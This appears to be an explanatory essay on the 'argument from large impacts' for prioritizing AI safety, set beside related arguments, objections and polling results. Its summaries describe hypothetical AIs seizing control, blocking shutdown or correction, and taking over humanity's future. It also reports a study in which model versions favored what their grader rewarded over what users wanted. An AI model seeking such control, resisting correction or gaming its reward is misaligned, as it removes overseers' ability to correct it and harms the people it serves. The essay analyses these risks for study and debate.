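# The argument from large impacts for prioritizing AI safety work

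## What the argument says and where it came from

The argument from large impacts is one of several arguments for making AI safety a priority. Its central idea is that advanced AI will probably change the world so much that learning how to direct the change could be very valuable, even if nobody can yet describe how things would go wrong. Richard Ngo, then a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, named the argument in January 2019, when he put it last on a list of six. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was already using a version of it in 2016.

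Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky cited a stricter definition, under which an AGI could do any intellectual task that a person can. He distinguished AGI from superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect far better than people's in nearly every field.

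AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Some writers use the term only for technical research, while others include policy. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe safety and alignment as efforts that people often combine.

Longtermism is the view that effects on future generations are among the most important effects of what we do now. Its critics tend to define it more strongly. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines it as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions, so that a change in the probability of human extinction outweighs building a hospital today.

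Calling a problem a priority implies that extra work on it would do more good than extra work on most other problems. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, usually judge this by three criteria. Scale is how many people a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness is how little work it already receives, and tractability is how much difference a given amount of extra work would make. An enormous problem can still be a poor choice if thousands of people already work on it or if nobody can do anything about it. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, applied these criteria to AI in a second 2016 post, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, calling scale "importance".

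### The conference and the post

In early January 2019 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a meeting in Puerto Rico called Beneficial AGI. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) describes a two-day technical workshop followed by a conference of two and a half days, with AI researchers from universities and companies alongside people from economics, law, policy, ethics and philosophy. The institute had held similar meetings in 2015 and 2017, but this time it wanted to look further ahead, to AGI.

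The participants agreed on little. The organizers had surveyed them and planned several panels around the questions that divided them most, including whether to build superintelligence at all, who or what should be in control, and what should happen to humans. At the workshop, three participants debated whether future AGI systems would optimize a single long-term goal, a question important to the field's founding argument.

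Ngo attended the Future of Life Institute's Beneficial AGI conference. His biography in *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) lists him on DeepMind's AGI safety team, where he worked mainly on reward modeling (training a model of what people prefer, which then supplies the reward signal for another AI system). He had earlier analyzed approaches to AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford. He later joined OpenAI's governance team, then left to work independently.

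In Puerto Rico, Ngo was struck by the variety of reasons people gave for thinking AI safety important. He had noticed different lines of thought before, but had taken them for facets of one idea. Now he counted at least six arguments, any one of which a person could believe without believing the others. He published the list on his blog on 21 January and on the Effective Altruism Forum two days later. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) warned that the categories were subjective and overlapped a good deal, and that he was giving his own interpretation of each argument without necessarily endorsing any. The post therefore does not present the argument from large impacts as his personal case for AI safety. The list is evidence that these reasons were in circulation among people who already cared about AGI, but it does not show how many held each one.

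Ngo was unsure what to make of finding so many arguments. More arguments for a claim normally make it more likely to be true. But weak arguments are easy to make up, and when a field's reasons change while its conclusion stays the same, one should suspect that people wanted the conclusion first. He called this weak evidence against the arguments, but countered it with a comparison he credited to Beth Barnes, then a research assistant at DeepMind. Someone worrying about nuclear weapons before they existed could have feared deliberate use, accidental use, a chain reaction much larger than anyone expected, or political upheaval. Campaigners in the 1930s might have disagreed about which of these mattered, and the overall worry would still have been sound.

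### The wording

Ngo ordered his list roughly from the most specific and actionable argument to the most general, which is how large impacts came to be last. His statement of it is one sentence long and has three parts:

- **Uncertainty.** We may be very unsure what the development and deployment of AGI will look like.
- **Impact.** It nevertheless seems likely that AGI will have a very large impact on the world.
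- **Conclusion.** Further investigation into how to direct that impact "could prove very valuable".

Uncertainty usually weakens an argument about AI risk, because each detail it assumes about the future might turn out false. It weakens the argument from large impacts less, because the claim about impact is supposed to hold across most of the ways AGI could arrive. For example, Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed that advanced AI might come as a large collection of separate services rather than a single agent with its own goals. In a comment on the post, a reader objected that all six arguments assumed an agent. Ngo was skeptical of Drexler's picture, but replied that if it were accurate, it would heavily weaken the first two arguments on his list, somewhat weaken the third, and not much affect the rest, including the argument from large impacts.

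The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) also argues from uncertainty to research. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* offers what he calls an ultra-minimal argument for worrying about AI, under the motto that high-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research. But Chappell starts from a risk too large to neglect, whereas Ngo's sentence does not mention risk.

Ngo concludes only that investigation "could" be valuable. This gives someone who accepts it a reason to want people studying the question, but a much stronger argument would be needed to rank AI above malaria or nuclear war. Of the three criteria, the argument is almost entirely about scale. It does not address neglectedness, and it involves tractability only through the hope that research will find something useful.

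To get from there to a priority one has to add a comparison with other problems. The research group AI Impacts did so in a page that credits Ngo with the name, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021). Its reconstruction runs:

1. Advanced AI will probably have a large impact on the world when it arrives, compared with other developments.
2. It is therefore more likely than other developments to alter humanity's long-term course.
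3. Other things being equal, a development with larger effects on the future is more likely to be worth influencing.
4. Other things may not be equal, since some developments are easier to influence than others, but AI at present looks tractable.
5. Advanced AI is therefore especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

The fourth step is a factual claim that has no counterpart in Ngo's sentence. None of the five steps involves a risk, yet AI Impacts presents them as an argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or some equally permanent ruin. Someone who expected AGI to turn out wonderfully could accept all five, provided they thought some effort now would make it turn out even better.

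### The weak and the strong version

Ngo gave two versions of the argument. The weak version says that AGI will change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and will therefore alter the course of the long-term future. This inference assumes that economic changes of that size have permanent effects, which Ngo did not state. Karnofsky had stated this premise three years earlier, when he wrote that he believed the agricultural and industrial revolutions had fundamentally and permanently changed the nature of civilization.

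The weak version of the argument doesn't depend on machines breaking or disobeying, or on people misusing them. It is consistent with AGI making everyone rich and with AGI killing everyone, and it includes no estimate of which is more likely.

The strong version starts from the premises that humans have a large degree of control over the world because of their intelligence, and that AGI will make them the second most intelligent species on the planet. It concludes that we should expect control of our future to pass to the more intelligent entities unless people can find a reliable and practical way to prevent this, and Ngo wrote that so far "we have not discovered any". Ngo specified an outcome, the loss of human control, but did not explain here why the AI systems would want control or how they would get it, whether by force, by stealth or because people gradually handed it over. Ngo also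 did not explain why this outcome would be bad, and entities in charge of our future might conceivably look after us.

The strong version also requires more capable AI than the definition of AGI does. A machine that only matched people would not put them in second place, so the argument depends on systems that clearly surpass them, closer to Bostrom's superintelligence.

Despite their names, the strong and weak versions differ in more than degree. Someone can expect AGI to transform the economy and still think it will remain a tool under human control. AI Impacts treats the strong version as a separate argument, and Ngo later moved it into a larger argument about misaligned AI.

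In *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development* (2021), Sam Clarke, a researcher on AI risk and governance, distinguishes arguments by how much detail they include about how AI will develop or how it threatens the future. General arguments include few such details, while the most specific ones include a complete threat model, an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. Clarke's example of a highly general argument has only two premises: AI on the scale of the industrial revolution may plausibly arrive this century, and if it does, it is probably one of our best bets for shaping the long-term future for the better. The weak version is similarly general. The strong version is somewhat more specific because it specifies a kind of outcome, though not how that outcome would come about.

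### Garfinkel's talk and Open Philanthropy's case

For the weak version Ngo pointed to a talk that Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had given in 2018 at EA Global London, a conference for effective altruists. Garfinkel, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, called it the "AI is a big deal" argument and set out three premises:

1. The future is what matters most, in the sense that an impact which carries forward to later generations is likely to be more ethically pressing than one which affects only the world today.
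2. Technological progress will probably make the future very different, just as it has made the present very different from the world of a thousand years ago.
3. Among the technologies likely to bring especially large changes, AI stands out.

These premises are supposed to imply that working on AI is a very good way to have leverage over the future, meaning the ability to change an outcome in a lasting and foreseeably good way. Garfinkel found much to agree with in the premises. He supported the claim about AI by arguing that machines able to do everything people can do, perhaps much more capably, seem at least physically possible, and that a world with such machines would look very different from ours whatever else was true of it. But he set out the argument to criticize it. He doubted that the conclusion follows, and Ngo mentioned this doubt to his own readers in one sentence.

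Garfinkel's version states its values explicitly. Its opening premise is stronger than longtermism in the mild sense, but weaker than longtermism as AlgorithmWatch defines it. Ngo's general statement has no such premise. Someone who cared only about people now alive could accept that directing the impact of AGI would be very valuable, as long as AGI came within those people's lifetimes. The weak version, however, includes a clause about the long-term future, so it relies on values closer to Garfinkel's.

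Ngo's post may also draw on an answer Garfinkel gave after the talk. Asked how to study the case for prioritizing AI, Garfinkel recommended talking to lots of people who worried about it and finding out precisely which reasons they found compelling. He had begun doing this and had found the reasons diverse and mostly unwritten. Ngo's list is close to what he was asking for, and it was published before the talk's transcript, which went up on the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 February 2019.

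Karnofsky made the same argument earlier, in a post of May 2016. To judge how important a cause could be, he proposed asking what the most significant developments in history were and whether anything in that cause might compare. He thought that nothing in most causes would, but that AI might. He therefore defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Both revolutions came largely from applying human intelligence to develop new technologies and ideas, and both happened within the last 10,000 years or so, so he thought it a mistake to dismiss another such transition as unprecedented. He put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Karnofsky explicitly set aside the risks of AI, so the post, like the weak version of the argument, is about how large AI's impact could be and not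 about what could go wrong.

However, the definition changes the argument's logic. Ngo's claim that AGI would have a large impact is a prediction and might be false. Karnofsky's transformative AI has a large impact by definition, so the open question is whether and when it will come. It also need not be AGI. His more detailed definition covers any of three things: AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing some technology that then drives the transition; AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016 or over half of total wages; and a technology centered on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

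The argument relies on a historical comparison that readers found hard to apply. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four such definitions, including Karnofsky's, and concluded that all were somewhat ambiguous.

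Open Philanthropy later wrote that it began funding work on AI risk "in part" because it thought AI could be transformative. Karnofsky gave the rest of the reasoning in his second post, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, which discussed accidents and misuse. He could think of no other development as likely to be so transformative on a similar time frame, with such a wide gap between the best and worst imaginable outcomes. The weak version of the argument doesn't need the claim about that gap. His biggest reservation had long been tractability, because work on a technology so distant and so little understood "could easily be futile". He went ahead once he believed that some technical work on accident risks was already worth doing, however long transformative AI might take.

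## How it differs from the other five arguments on Ngo's list

Unlike the other five arguments on Ngo's list, the weak version of the argument from large impacts doesn't describe a way for advanced AI to do harm. This makes it harder to refute than the others, and less useful to someone deciding what work to do.

### The five arguments

The first argument on the list is that maximizers are dangerous. Ngo credits it to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founders of the field. It starts from the claim that a superintelligent AGI will act as if it were maximizing expected utility, which means scoring every possible outcome, weighting each score by the outcome's probability, and picking the action with the highest total. Nobody can write down a scoring rule that fully captures human values. An AI that optimizes hard for any other rule will quickly seize control, because control helps with almost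 any goal, and will then build a future containing very little that people value. Once it passes human level, it will improve very fast and prevent anyone from changing it or shutting it down. By 2019, Drexler and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had disputed the relevance of expected utility, while the economist Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had doubted that intelligence would jump so suddenly.

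If someone did find the right scoring rule, they would still face the target loading problem, which is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to build an agent that actually tries to follow such a rule. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans want many other things. Machine learning has a similar difficulty, since developers can reward a system on only a finite number of examples, and it may generalize from them in ways that a person wouldn't. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that as training went on, versions of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training increasingly favored what they believed their grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted. This is the kind of wrong target the argument describes, although the developers could still test and retrain the model.

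The prosaic alignment problem comes from Christiano. "Prosaic" AGI would replicate human behavior without any breakthrough in our understanding of intelligence. Such systems would soon control the most important companies, earn most of the money and have enough political influence to block limits on their use. A company or country that slowed down to align its AI more carefully would lose out to its competitors. As the systems passed human level, people could no longer understand their decisions well enough to correct them. AIs that did not prioritize human values would end up controlling most of the resources in the far future, even if no single AI seized power.

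The human safety problem, which Ngo took mainly from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, is that even an AI that perfectly carried out the values of a very altruistic person might produce a bad future, because no human is safe with absolute power. Power corrupts, but Ngo also worried that human values, though coherent in ordinary life, may become incoherent in extreme conditions. He expected that if his own brain ran for a billion years, his values would drift in ways he would now reject. A committee would be less erratic than one person, but he didn't think any known institution would be much safer over such timescales.

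Misuse and vulnerabilities could be catastrophic even if an AI always did what people intended. Someone could use it to invent weapons, or rulers could use automated surveillance and enforcement to make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow. Bugs could wreck a huge project such as engineering the climate, and hackers could attack infrastructure. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Ngo separated misuse from human safety by imagining a world run by a few wise and benevolent people with an obedient AGI. Misuse would no longer be a danger, but the rulers' values might still go wrong in the long run.

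The table compares all six arguments, with the two versions of the large impacts argument on separate rows. Ngo did not say what work each argument supports or what would refute it, so the last two columns are inferences from the arguments.

| Argument | What it assumes | Harm it predicts | Work it supports | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizers are dangerous | Superintelligent AI maximizes a utility function and improves very fast | AI seizes control and builds a future with little that people value | Specifying human values, or designing AI that isn't a maximizer | Very capable AI that doesn't act like a maximizer, or progress slow enough for people to correct mistakes |
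| Target loading | Developers can't reliably give an AI the goal they have in mind | AI pursues some other goal | Studying how training shapes goals and how to check them | A reliable way to instill and verify a chosen goal |
| Prosaic alignment | AGI needs no new theory of intelligence, and competition punishes caution | AIs that don't prioritize human values come to control most resources | Cheap alignment methods, and ways to supervise decisions too complex for people | Supervision that keeps up with AI, or an effective agreement to slow down |
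| Human safety | No person or known institution keeps acceptable values with great power over very long periods | The people in charge drift toward terrible values | Designing institutions, studying how values change | A procedure that keeps values acceptable for millennia |
| Misuse and vulnerabilities | Some people with access to powerful AI will be malicious, careless or unlucky | New weapons, lasting dictatorship, failed megaprojects, attacks on infrastructure | Security, limits on access, international coordination | Defenses that reliably outpace attacks |
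| Large impacts, weak version | AGI is at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution | None in particular | Finding out how to direct the impact | Modest effects from AGI, or effects that nobody can steer |
| Large impacts, strong version | Control goes to the most intelligent entities unless people prevent it | Humans lose control of the future | Finding reliable ways to keep control | Evidence that greater intelligence doesn't bring control |

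These kinds of work can conflict. A reliable way to make AI obey its user would solve much of the target loading problem, but it would also make AI more useful to a dictator. Someone who accepts only the weak version has a reason to investigate both problems but not to prioritize one over the other.

### If AI arrives as services

Changing an assumption that several of the arguments share shows which ones depend on it. Ngo's reply about Drexler's AI services made such a change, which weakened the maximizer and target loading arguments most, weakened the prosaic alignment argument somewhat, and hardly affected the other three.

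Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI services that each perform certain tasks and together could eventually perform almost any task, including developing new services. His example of a safe service is language translation, which might reach a superintelligent level. Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) summarizes the reason for optimism: each service would be fairly specialized and "myopic", meaning it would optimize its performance on the current task and not the whole future.

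The arguments fare so differently for fairly clear reasons. If no AI system has a long-term goal, none has a motive to seize control, and developers have no overall goal to get wrong. Part of the prosaic alignment problem remains, because competition could still push people to hand over most of the economy to AI services that nobody fully understands. The human safety and misuse arguments depend on what people are like. Drexler himself warned that AI services could empower bad actors, make addictive applications easier to build and help someone develop dangerous agents.

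Ngo's verdict on large impacts fits the weak version better than the strong one. David Rooke objected in a comment on the post that services are not a species. Ngo agreed that the strong version described AI as a species, but wasn't sure that this conflicted with Drexler's model, because saying AI will never be agent-like would be a very strong claim. If AI did remain a set of narrow services, though, it is hard to see what would take control from people.

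The weak version doesn't have this problem. Ngo doubted Drexler's framework as a whole because he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weaker ones would be hard to combine well enough to compete with a unified agent. But he was sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed. He thought this might bring "massive societal shifts", which would be a large impact without any agent, before AI became dangerous as an adversary.

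This robustness matters less if AI is unlikely to take the form of services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, argues that Drexler neglected foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Drexler seemed to envisage a separate model, trained from scratch, for each task in the economy.

### The second species argument

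In a later note on the post, Ngo wrote that he now considered the maximizer, target loading and prosaic alignment arguments, along with the strong version of large impacts, to be facets of one core argument, which he called the second species argument. He also no longer really thought of human safety as an AI safety problem. That leaves misuse and the weak version of large impacts as separate arguments.

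He set out the combined argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020). Without a concerted effort to prevent it, he argued, there is a significant chance that:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours, so that they aim for outcomes we would consider undesirable.
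4. The development of such AIs will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

In the 2019 strong version, control followed directly from intelligence, whereas this argument also includes goals. In his conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo explained that humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as through intelligence. Predicting what AGIs will do therefore requires thinking about their motivations, and he admitted that his reasoning on this might rely too much on comparing AGIs with people.

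Ngo was most confident in the first premise, then in the fourth, the third and the second, in each case assuming that the earlier premises in the list were true. The argument needs all four, so its probability is the product of these conditional probabilities:

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Ngo gave no figures, but if each factor were 80%, for example, the product would be about 41%. The weak version doesn't need the premises about goals, so it can still hold if they are false. Ngo similarly wrote that even if the second species argument was wrong, AI would probably still be transformative and people should try to minimize its other harms. But he gave little credence to arguments that structural changes, such as a greater concentration of economic power, would do long-term damage, because hardly anyone had investigated how that would happen.

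Ngo also relied on the scale of the event to explain why people should take the second species argument seriously. He borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which humanity receives a message that aliens will land in the next century. People might doubt the message, and doubt that the aliens would be hostile, but they should still put a lot of effort into making the landing go well. Ngo warned against taking this reasoning too far, for example by claiming that AI safety should remain a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%. He thought such a low probability would probably mean that the field's concepts were confused and needed sorting out first.

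The comparison with species has drawn objections. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't dominated them in any clear sense. "Cognitive abilities" is also a very broad term, since a calculator is better at sums than any human but doesn't dominate anyone. Humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets them communicate and store what they learn. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, added that powerful countries don't usually wipe out weaker ones, and that most colonies eventually became independent.

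The elephants show that intelligence isn't enough for dominance, but they lack the technology and large-scale cooperation that Ngo expected superintelligent AIs to have. The objection about culture is harder to answer, because it means an AI could be smarter than any individual person and still be much weaker than humanity. But AIs could pool their knowledge too, and Ngo expected copying and cultural learning among many AGIs to be important in the transition to superintelligence. The colonial example counts more against extinction than against a loss of control, because colonized peoples did lose control of their countries, often for generations.

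### Whether so many arguments are a bad sign

David Moss, a researcher in effective altruism, disputed Ngo's worry about motivated reasoning. Moss said that a change of reasons is suspicious when someone's original reason turns out to be weak and they switch to another, but that several reasons might also be true at once. He argued that a powerful agent could well be dangerous in more than one way, and that many of the arguments were so similar that a person might move between them simply by thinking more clearly. Ngo agreed that the evidence was weak, but noted that newer safety researchers seemed to consider a sudden intelligence explosion less likely, even though it was a key part of the maximizer argument.

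Dai objected that many of the other arguments had appeared in early discussions, but with less emphasis or in less clear write-ups. For example, Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, an idea that already allowed for flaws in human values. Dai and others had also feared early on that competition among many AIs might lead to bad outcomes.

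Ngo suggested three explanations for the changes he had noticed over the past decade. New people might have entered the field because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and formed their own. Some of the original proponents might have changed their minds, or only the emphasis might have changed. He thought the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai replied that both would happen to some extent even in an important field, so they should count against it only if they happened more than expected.

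Bayes' rule makes the disagreement clearer. The odds that AI safety is important should change by this ratio:

P(these changes, if AI safety is important) ÷ P(these changes, if it isn't)

Dai thought the changes were about what one would expect if the field were important. This concerns the numerator of the likelihood ratio, and the changes count against the field only if they would have been more likely had it been unimportant. Ngo replied that he had found more changes than he had expected, which slightly lowered his opinion of the original arguments and so his confidence in the conclusion. This is consistent with Dai's view, since Ngo was correcting an overly high opinion and did not think the field's case was poor.

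The comparison with early fears about nuclear weapons supports Moss's point, since several of those dangers were real at once. But we know that only in hindsight. People have also had many different reasons for fears that came to nothing, and we can't tell from the comparison whether fears about AI are more like those or the nuclear ones.

Ngo's later note makes the number of arguments less important for either side. If four of them are facets of one argument, they aren't four independent reasons to worry, and a researcher who moves from one to another hasn't changed their mind much. Grace and Young similarly caution that the ten arguments on their own list often don't rely on independent scenarios or evidence. The weak version is the easiest to fall back on when a more specific argument fails, so it is particularly open to the suspicion of motivated reasoning. But Karnofsky was already using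 it in 2016, when the specific arguments still had many defenders.

### How persuasive people find it

In 2024 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Nathan Young polled members of the American public on their list of ten arguments, which included large impacts. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll of about 570 people over four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Some instead read a control, an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production, which was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

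The arguments had little effect. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged, and the average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3%. The large impacts argument was among the least effective at raising estimates, along with arguments about systems that nobody understands and about competition between many agents. An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective. The most effective arguments were about people having very different values, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for humans to control. The second species argument was less effective than these three.

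The ranking is hard to trust because the control, an irrelevant passage about music, scored much like a real argument. It was third worst at raising estimates but third best for being compelling. The groups were also small. If the 500 people were spread evenly over the ten arguments and the control, about 45 read each one, and only about 16 of those changed their estimate. Counterarguments had a larger effect than the choice of argument. In the first round, which included them, 21 people lowered their estimate and 7 raised it.

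The poll was also a poor test of the argument from large impacts. In Grace and Young's list, the argument's conclusion is that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks, whereas Ngo had concluded that investigating how to direct the impact could be very valuable. Someone could find Ngo's version persuasive without changing their estimate of the chance of extinction, which was the only thing the poll measured before and after.

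A later survey of specialists did not test the argument either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave each of 111 AI experts one of four readings: Russell on alignment, a broad warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a near-future AI scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a baseline, an ordinary news article about AI. Joy's essay is the closest to the argument from large impacts, but it focuses on technologies other than AI. Field found no statistically significant difference between the readings' effects, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

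Field's results are more informative about what experts already believed. Their opinions formed two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Before the readings, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents agreed with both statements, since the percentages add up to 114%. Those experts would reject the second premise of the second species argument, but could still accept the misuse argument or the weak version of large impacts. The sample may overrepresent people interested in safety, as only about 10% of those invited replied.

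## Whether a large impact is a reason to act

Even if AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whether anyone should work on it depends on what the work would achieve. Garfinkel made this objection to the "AI is a big deal" argument in his 2018 talk. The wheel, steel, the steam engine and electricity were among the most transformative technologies ever developed, but he found it very hard to imagine what an individual could have done early in their development to have a lasting and foreseeably good effect.

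He asked his audience to picture an Englishman in 1780 who wants to make "this industry thing" go well, in a way that would still benefit the world today. The industrial revolution was about to have enormous effects, but it isn't clear that the Englishman could have done much to influence them. He might have persuaded a mill owner to treat workers better, which would have been well worth doing, but he'd have had no reason to expect the change to last two centuries.

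The Englishman lacked leverage. Long-term importance may be necessary for leverage, but it isn't sufficient, because the outcome must also be undecided. The requirement that the effect last is demanding too. Garfinkel thought AI might well make war between great powers more likely, for example by changing which countries are powerful or by making miscalculation easier, and he wanted much more research on this. But he doubted that even a mid-sized war by historical standards would have a big effect on the far future, and admitted that this was a somewhat callous view.

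Someone who mainly cares about people alive today can use a lower standard, since they value preventing a war even if the effects don't last a thousand years. The objection is therefore most damaging to the weak version of the argument, which relies on long-term effects.

### Replies to the objection

Ngo guessed, in a parenthetical reply to Garfinkel, that because AI will develop more quickly than industry did, power will be more concentrated during the transition, which will make its long-term effects easier to influence. Nobody was in charge of the industrial revolution, but if a handful of companies and governments are in charge of AI, a person who works for or advises one of them might have a lot of influence.

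This was only a guess, and speed also has a disadvantage. Garfinkel discussed the advantages of gradual change in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. He said it lets people do useful work ahead of time, set up institutions, and learn from small failures before systems become powerful enough to cause large ones. He acknowledged that decades of warning hadn't led to an adequate response to climate change, but thought people were still much better off than if they had woken up one day to a different climate. A fast transition would leave fewer people to persuade, but they might not listen, and there would be less time to find out what to persuade them of.

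A commenter on the transcript of Garfinkel's talk thought the comparison with industry failed for another reason, the serious chance that an AI accident will kill everyone. People can make this less likely by doing safety research and discouraging arms races. The commenter could think of only two other risks in history on that scale, nuclear war and pandemics. If this is right, AI clearly offers leverage, because extinction is avoidable, permanent and foreseeably bad. But this reply depends on a particular danger, not on the size of AI's impact. Anyone who relies on it loses the main advantage of the weak version, which is that it doesn't require a threat model, and has to show that such accidents are likely. In 2018 Garfinkel found the published case for this thin. It consisted mostly of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and hardly any skeptical experts had written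 detailed replies.

Another commenter pointed out that a triangular wheel wouldn't have worked, whereas many different kinds of AI system might become very powerful. The most effective kind might not win, because of branding, market conditions and the cost of switching systems. What people do now could therefore affect what future AI looks like. This is a good reason to think that AI could develop in more than one way, but we would still face the Englishman's other difficulty of knowing which kind will turn out better in the long run.

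A member of Garfinkel's audience suggested that AI is different because it is a problem-solving machine. Garfinkel thought the best reason for treating it differently was that people might hand over more and more responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back. He found this fairly plausible over a very long period, but he wasn't optimistic that anyone working today could do much to shape a handover that took a thousand years. That doubt would be much weaker if the handover took only a few decades.

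Garfinkel still put AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above" most alternatives, because it had at least plausible ways to help and no cause offered a sure way to improve the long-term future. He also considered the work extremely neglected, estimating that probably fewer than a hundred people were doing it with very long-term effects in mind. Another commenter took the neglect as a possible sign that the problem wasn't tractable, if people had known for at least five years that AI might cause instability and had made no progress.

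Garfinkel saw one advantage in working on nuclear war or pandemics. Nuclear war has almost happened before, and he thought it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover from one. This puts a rough minimum on the value of preventing it. He couldn't find a similar minimum for AI, although he still thought it was possibly the most promising area. In the 2020 interview he supported further growth in AI safety, but worried that effective altruists were signaling that AI was the most important problem by such a large margin that people doing other good work should switch to it. He wanted much better analysis of the arguments before he would feel comfortable giving that advice.

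### Multiplying size by influence

A calculation with invented numbers makes the objection more precise. Suppose that 100 units of value depend on whether AI goes well, and that a year of one person's work raises the chance of a good outcome by one in a million. A pandemic puts only 10 units at stake, but a year's work on it shifts the odds by one in ten thousand. The expected value of the year's work is the stake multiplied by the change in probability:

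- **AI:** 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001 units
- **Pandemic:** 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 units

The pandemic is the smaller problem, but work on it does ten times as much good. Work on AI would do as much good if a year of it shifted the odds by one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. Nobody can measure such small changes in probability directly, so two sensible people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about either change and rank the problems differently.

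The size of a problem still matters because it sets an upper limit on the value of working on it. Work can't raise a probability by more than 1, so if only 0.0005 units are at stake, even complete control over the outcome is worth less than the year spent on the pandemic. Size can therefore rule out small problems with confidence, but it's much less useful for choosing between large ones.

Ngo's conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that AI should be a priority, because it is only about investigation. Suppose that a study uses resources worth 2 units and might discover a way of influencing AI that is worth 50 units. On average, the study is worth doing if its chance of success is more than 2 ÷ 50, or 4%. A 10% chance gives an expected net gain of 3 units, while a 1% chance gives an expected net loss of 1.5 units.

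The 50 units must be the benefit that remains after paying to use the discovery, and should include only what wouldn't have come about without the study. If there is an even chance that someone else would have made the same discovery just as soon, the study is worth only 25 units when it succeeds, and the chance of success has to exceed 8%. A study that finds nothing can also be useful if it stops people from spending money on a hopeless plan.

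A person can doubt that anyone currently knows how to influence AI's long-term effects and still fund research to find out. The Englishman of 1780 might have done better to study industry than to try to redirect it. However, the 4% has to come from evidence about what research can discover, not from the argument itself, and a study of pandemics might have better odds. The case for research also gets weaker if years of study turn up nothing.

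Ngo thought more descriptions of how people might deploy AGI, with matching threat models, would be particularly useful. He also wanted researchers to state which problem their work addressed and what it had to assume. He thought a lot of this work didn't require a technical background. Garfinkel suggested that examining the case for prioritizing AI might be especially valuable, because it could affect how effective altruists spent their money for years. At the time, AI accounted for only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants.

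### What counts as a development

AI Impacts listed several objections to its own five-step version of the argument, and some of them are serious.

One problem is that it isn't clear what counts as a "development". Modern science might count as one, and so might global agriculture surviving another year. AI could be one development, or each small improvement to an algorithm could be a separate one. A development looks bigger the more things we include in it, so AI may seem especially big partly because of how we have grouped things. In the example above, someone could divide AI into ten developments with 10 units at stake in each. None of them would then be bigger than the pandemic, although nothing in the world would have changed.

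It's also unclear what we should measure AI's impact against. The impact might be large relative to a world that never gets AI, or to one that stays much as it is now forever. But both worlds are very unlikely, and AI Impacts asked why the difference between them and ours should affect the value of trying to influence AI.

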